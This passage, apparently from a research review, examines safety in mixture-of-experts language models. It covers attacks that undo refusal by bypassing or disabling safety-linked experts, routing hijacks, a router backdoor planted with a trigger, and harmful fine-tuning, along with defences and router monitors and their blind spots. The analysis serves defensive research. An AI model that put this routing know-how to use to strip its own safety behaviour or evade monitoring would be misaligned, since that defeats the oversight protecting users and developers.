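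There is moderate evidence that refusal depends on particular groups of experts. SAFEX found similar drops in refusals in four models, and the random placements in MASCing show that the choice of experts matters. But no study has shown that disabling a single expert makes refusals collapse, and the groups in SAFEX account for only about a quarter of the refusals in most of the models tested. A convincing test would compare disabling those groups with disabling many random groups matched for layer and use, and would measure refusals, coherent harmful answers and general ability each time.

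Refusal directions seem too common among experts to distinguish safety experts from the rest. In Mixtral without a system prompt, the best vector from a randomly chosen expert led the model to answer 72 percent of the 25 test prompts, nearly as many as the 84 percent for the best vector from a safety-associated expert.

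## Whether sparse routing makes safety training easier to undo

If refusal depends on particular groups of experts, someone might undo a model's safety training by keeping harmful requests away from them. *SEAL* and several other papers treat this as a weakness specific to MoE models. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A few experts carry much of the refusal behaviour.
2. A model that bypasses those experts keeps its general ability.
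3. Someone who wants harmful answers can make the model bypass them.
4. MoE models are therefore less robust than dense ones.

The conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise, because nothing in the first three concerns dense models.

### How well the premises hold

Refusal is more concentrated in some models than in others. Disabling the experts that *SAFEX* identified removed a noticeable share of refusals, but suppressing refusal-associated experts in gpt-oss-20b had almost no effect. Marbut and colleagues conclude that refusal is spread unevenly across the model and that no single mechanism controls it.

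The claim that general ability survives has better support. In te Lintelo and colleagues' study, changing the routing did little harm to general ability. In *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, training only OLMoE's routers on contaminated data changed the model's behaviour on inputs with a trigger, while its accuracy on clean inputs held. But the researchers had planted that behaviour, and removing most refusals could require wider changes.

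### Three levels of access

Someone with a model's weights can edit or retrain it, so they can certainly bypass its experts. *SEAL* reports that published attacks using this access claim to remove much of a model's safety behaviour by disabling a small share of its neurons. But the same person could remove the refusal direction from a dense model, and it is still unclear whether an MoE model loses its refusals with less effort or less damage to the model than a dense model does.

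Someone who controls inference, such as a company hosting the model, can alter router scores or activations while the model runs. Jiang, Huang and colleagues claim in *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety* that some routing configurations turn safe outputs into harmful ones. A host could also steer a dense model away from refusing. How much easier sparse routing makes this depends on how concentrated refusal is within the model and how much of the model's ability survives the change.

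Someone who can only send prompts has to influence routing through the text, so it is uncertain whether they can bypass safety training this way at all. In *RouteHijack*, Xu and Belguith (2026) claim an average success rate of 69.3 percent on seven MoE models, but they needed full access to an open-weight model to prepare the prompts.

### The missing comparison

A successful routing attack doesn't show that MoE models are less robust than dense ones. Suppose a general-purpose attack succeeds on 60 percent of harmful requests to a dense model and 30 percent to a matched MoE model, and a routing attack raises the MoE figure to 55 percent. The MoE model is still slightly more robust. A fair test would give attackers the same access and budget on both models and compare the most successful attack on each.

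Both models would also need the same safety training. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) notes that the researchers behind the HarmBench benchmark found no link between size and robustness within model families, and considered training data and procedure more important.

Two looser comparisons are evidence against the fragility argument. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Its one MoE model refused 99 percent of direct harmful requests, while three dense models refused 60 to 80 percent, but the models' training also differed.

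*Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral on insecure code and unsafe medical advice, then tested for broader misbehaviour. Models with sparser routing showed less of it. But with only three models, a perfect ordering by sparsity would occur by chance one time in six. The models also come from different developers, so differences other than routing could explain the result.

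### Training more experts to refuse

In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that ordinary safety training teaches the router to avoid unsafe experts without correcting them. They fine-tuned all of OLMoE's weights to refuse three styles of jailbreak, then made the trained model use the original model's routing while processing the prompt. They ran the same test with their own training method, RASA. The table gives the share of responses that a judge rated harmless, averaged over the three styles.

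| Model | With its own routing | With the original routing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27% | 27% |
| After full fine-tuning | nearly 100% | 57% |
| After RASA | 100% | 95% |

When run with the original routing, the fully fine-tuned model kept about 41 percent of its safety improvement, and the model trained with RASA kept about 94 percent. Full fine-tuning had changed how often the average expert ran by less than half a percentage point, so a small shift in routing can apparently account for more than half of the benefit of safety training.

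The test favours RASA because RASA trains experts while the router is frozen, which prepares them for routing close to the original. After full fine-tuning, the original routing can combine experts that had stopped running together by the end of training.

RASA alternates between training selected experts to refuse and training the router to treat the jailbreak version of a request like the plain version. It selects the experts that run more often when a jailbreak succeeds than when the model refuses the plain version of the same request. Most of these experts therefore lacked refusal behavior, and the training spreads it to more of the model.

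RASA also selected a fairly large number of experts in OLMoE, between 234 and 265 of the 384 in the first six layers and none in later layers. Liang and colleagues found that the average difference in expert use was similar in every layer, and that the early layers dominated the selection because their routing varied more from batch to batch. The choice of experts may therefore partly reflect noise.

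To check that the selected experts mattered, the researchers restored those experts' original weights in the trained model. This reduced harmless responses from 100 to 31 percent, while restoring random experts reduced them only to 92 percent. This control is weaker than it looks, because RASA had left most of the other experts unchanged, and restoring an unchanged expert does nothing. Transplanting the trained experts into the original model provides better evidence. It raised harmless responses from 10 to 74 percent, which shows that these experts can produce refusals under the original routers, but not that others couldn't have learned to. Training random experts instead of the selected ones lowered general ability and caused more unnecessary refusals.

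Refusal transferred poorly between jailbreak styles in Qwen3-30B-A3B. After training on one style, 100 percent of responses to that style were harmless, but in five of the six tests on a different style, 19 percent or fewer were. Training on all three styles gave 100 percent on each, but unnecessary refusals of harmless, sensitive-sounding requests rose from 5 to 24 percent. With full fine-tuning, the rate of these refusals was 50 to 97 percent. RASA had mostly small effects on knowledge and mathematics scores.

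### Putting refusal in the shared expert

*SEAL* trains only the shared experts, which run regardless of the router's choices. It adds small matrices, totaling at most 0.25 percent of the model's weights, and trains them on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. Averaged over four models, the attack success rate fell from 29 to 7 percent on plain harmful requests and from 56 to 41 percent on jailbreaks, while general ability scores dropped by about half a point.

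Safety training in the shared expert, which always runs, stopped only about a quarter of jailbreaks. It should have stopped most of them if jailbreaks worked mainly by steering tokens away from safety experts. The shared experts may be too small to override the rest of the layer, or jailbreaks may mostly work in some other way, such as by changing the harm signal that every expert receives. Comparing this training with the same amount of training in routed experts, or in a dense model, would show whether the shared expert is a particularly good place for safety training.

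The added training does little to protect against someone who retrains the model. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the average attack success rate was 64 percent with the added training and 78 percent without it. A variant that tries to preserve existing safety neurons did better on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (34 percent), but not on all the models.

### Keeping routing stable during fine-tuning

Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data, which may contain harmful examples. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, found that such training changes how the model routes harmful prompts, and that ordinary data can do so too. They measure this drift in each layer as

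$$d(x) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the router's probability for expert $i$ before fine-tuning and $q_i$ its probability afterwards. The drift is zero if nothing has changed. With two experts, a shift from probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 each gives a drift of 0.19.

The SafeMoE defence records the model's original routing for 100 harmful prompts. During fine-tuning, it periodically adds training steps that penalise drift from that routing. In five larger models, including gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B, harmful fine-tuning raised the share of unsafe answers to between 67 and 84 percent, and SafeMoE held it to between 2 and 8 percent. The defence was weakest for OLMoE trained to write database queries, where 17 percent of answers were unsafe. It added about 2 percent to training time and lowered task performance by about one point at most.

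Kim and colleagues also report that drift and unsafe answers rise together during training. This is weak evidence that drift causes the unsafe answers, since both could grow with the number of training steps. The penalty's success is stronger evidence, but the penalty may not work through routing alone. Router scores depend on the residual stream, so penalising drift also discourages earlier blocks from changing how they represent harmful prompts. A useful control would penalise changes along an equal number of random directions in the stream. If that worked equally well, stable representations would be the better explanation, and dense models could use the same defence.

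Four existing defences did worse than SafeMoE. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the defences being designed for dense models. But all eight models in the main experiments are mixtures of experts, so the results don't show that those defences would have worked better on a matched dense model.

SafeMoE preserves safety behaviour but adds little. When Liang and colleagues tested it against jailbreaks, it raised the share of harmless responses by only 4 to 8 percentage points, as expected if the original routing already let those jailbreaks through.

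### Monitoring the router

A safety team could also monitor which experts the router scores highest and raise an alarm when the pattern looks unsafe. The closest existing tool is the network that te Lintelo and colleagues trained to predict behaviour from router scores. For multi-turn jailbreaks, it correctly classified 91.5 percent of validation examples in Phi-3.5-MoE and 94.5 percent in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

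These figures don't show that it would work as a monitor. One class consisted of single harmful requests that the model refused and the other of successful jailbreak conversations, so the network could have learned to recognise long conversations. Neither class contained harmless prompts. Even if the 94.5 percent held equally for harmful and harmless traffic, a monitor screening 1,000 conversations that included one jailbreak would raise about 55 false alarms.

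If a layer's router is a linear map, any linear classifier on its scores is equivalent to a linear probe on the router's input. Monitoring the scores could take less compute, because a layer has far fewer scores than the residual stream has dimensions, but it can't detect anything that a good enough probe on the residual stream would miss.

### Biasing routing towards safe behaviour

The expert adjustments in MASCing, described in the previous section, can defend a model without retraining it. Their success depends on leaving the router some choice. When te Lintelo and colleagues forced the chosen experts to run instead of only raising their scores, the share of multi-turn jailbreaks that the models withstood fell from 83.9 to 69.0 percent. The strength of the adjustment matters even more. Qwen3-30B-A3B withstood 47 percent of these jailbreaks with no adjustment and 89 percent with the best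 one, but only 23 percent when that adjustment was made slightly stronger. An expert can evidently help on some tokens but do harm if it runs on nearly all of them.

### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail against an attacker who adapts to it. Liang and colleagues tested RASA on OLMoE against an attacker who could inspect the model and knew how the defence worked, but could change only the prompt. The attack succeeded 85 percent of the time on the original model, 60 percent after full fine-tuning and 12 percent after RASA. These results cover only one attack on one model. About half of the attacks that adapted to the model's replies over a longer conversation still succeeded against an extended version of RASA.

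Te Lintelo and colleagues used a language model as the attacker and told it that the target had a routing defence, but not which experts the defence adjusted. Across three target models, the defence raised the share of harmful objectives that the target resisted from 30.7 to 74.3 percent. The same models had resisted 86.0 percent when the attacks were fixed conversations.

*SEAL* considers a more limited form of adaptation, in which an attacker knows that the defence covers only shared experts and so targets the routed ones. The main SafeMoE experiments vary the share of harmful examples but include no attacker who designs the data to get round the penalty. SafeMoE also relies on the developer to run the training, because someone with the weights could leave the penalty out.

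### Removing experts before release

Defences based on refusal are weakest against people who have the weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) instead moves hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can remove. In a Qwen3.5 model, this cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 83.2 to 32.4 percent, where guessing would give 25. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 82.4 to 77.2 percent.

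RMU, an existing method for removing knowledge, left more of the hazardous knowledge in that model (44.1 percent) but didn't lower the general score. In Gemma 4, RMU did better on both tests, so removable experts aren't clearly the better option. Their advantage is that changing the routing can't bring back an expert missing from the released weights. Further training might still restore the knowledge, but these scores don't measure that.
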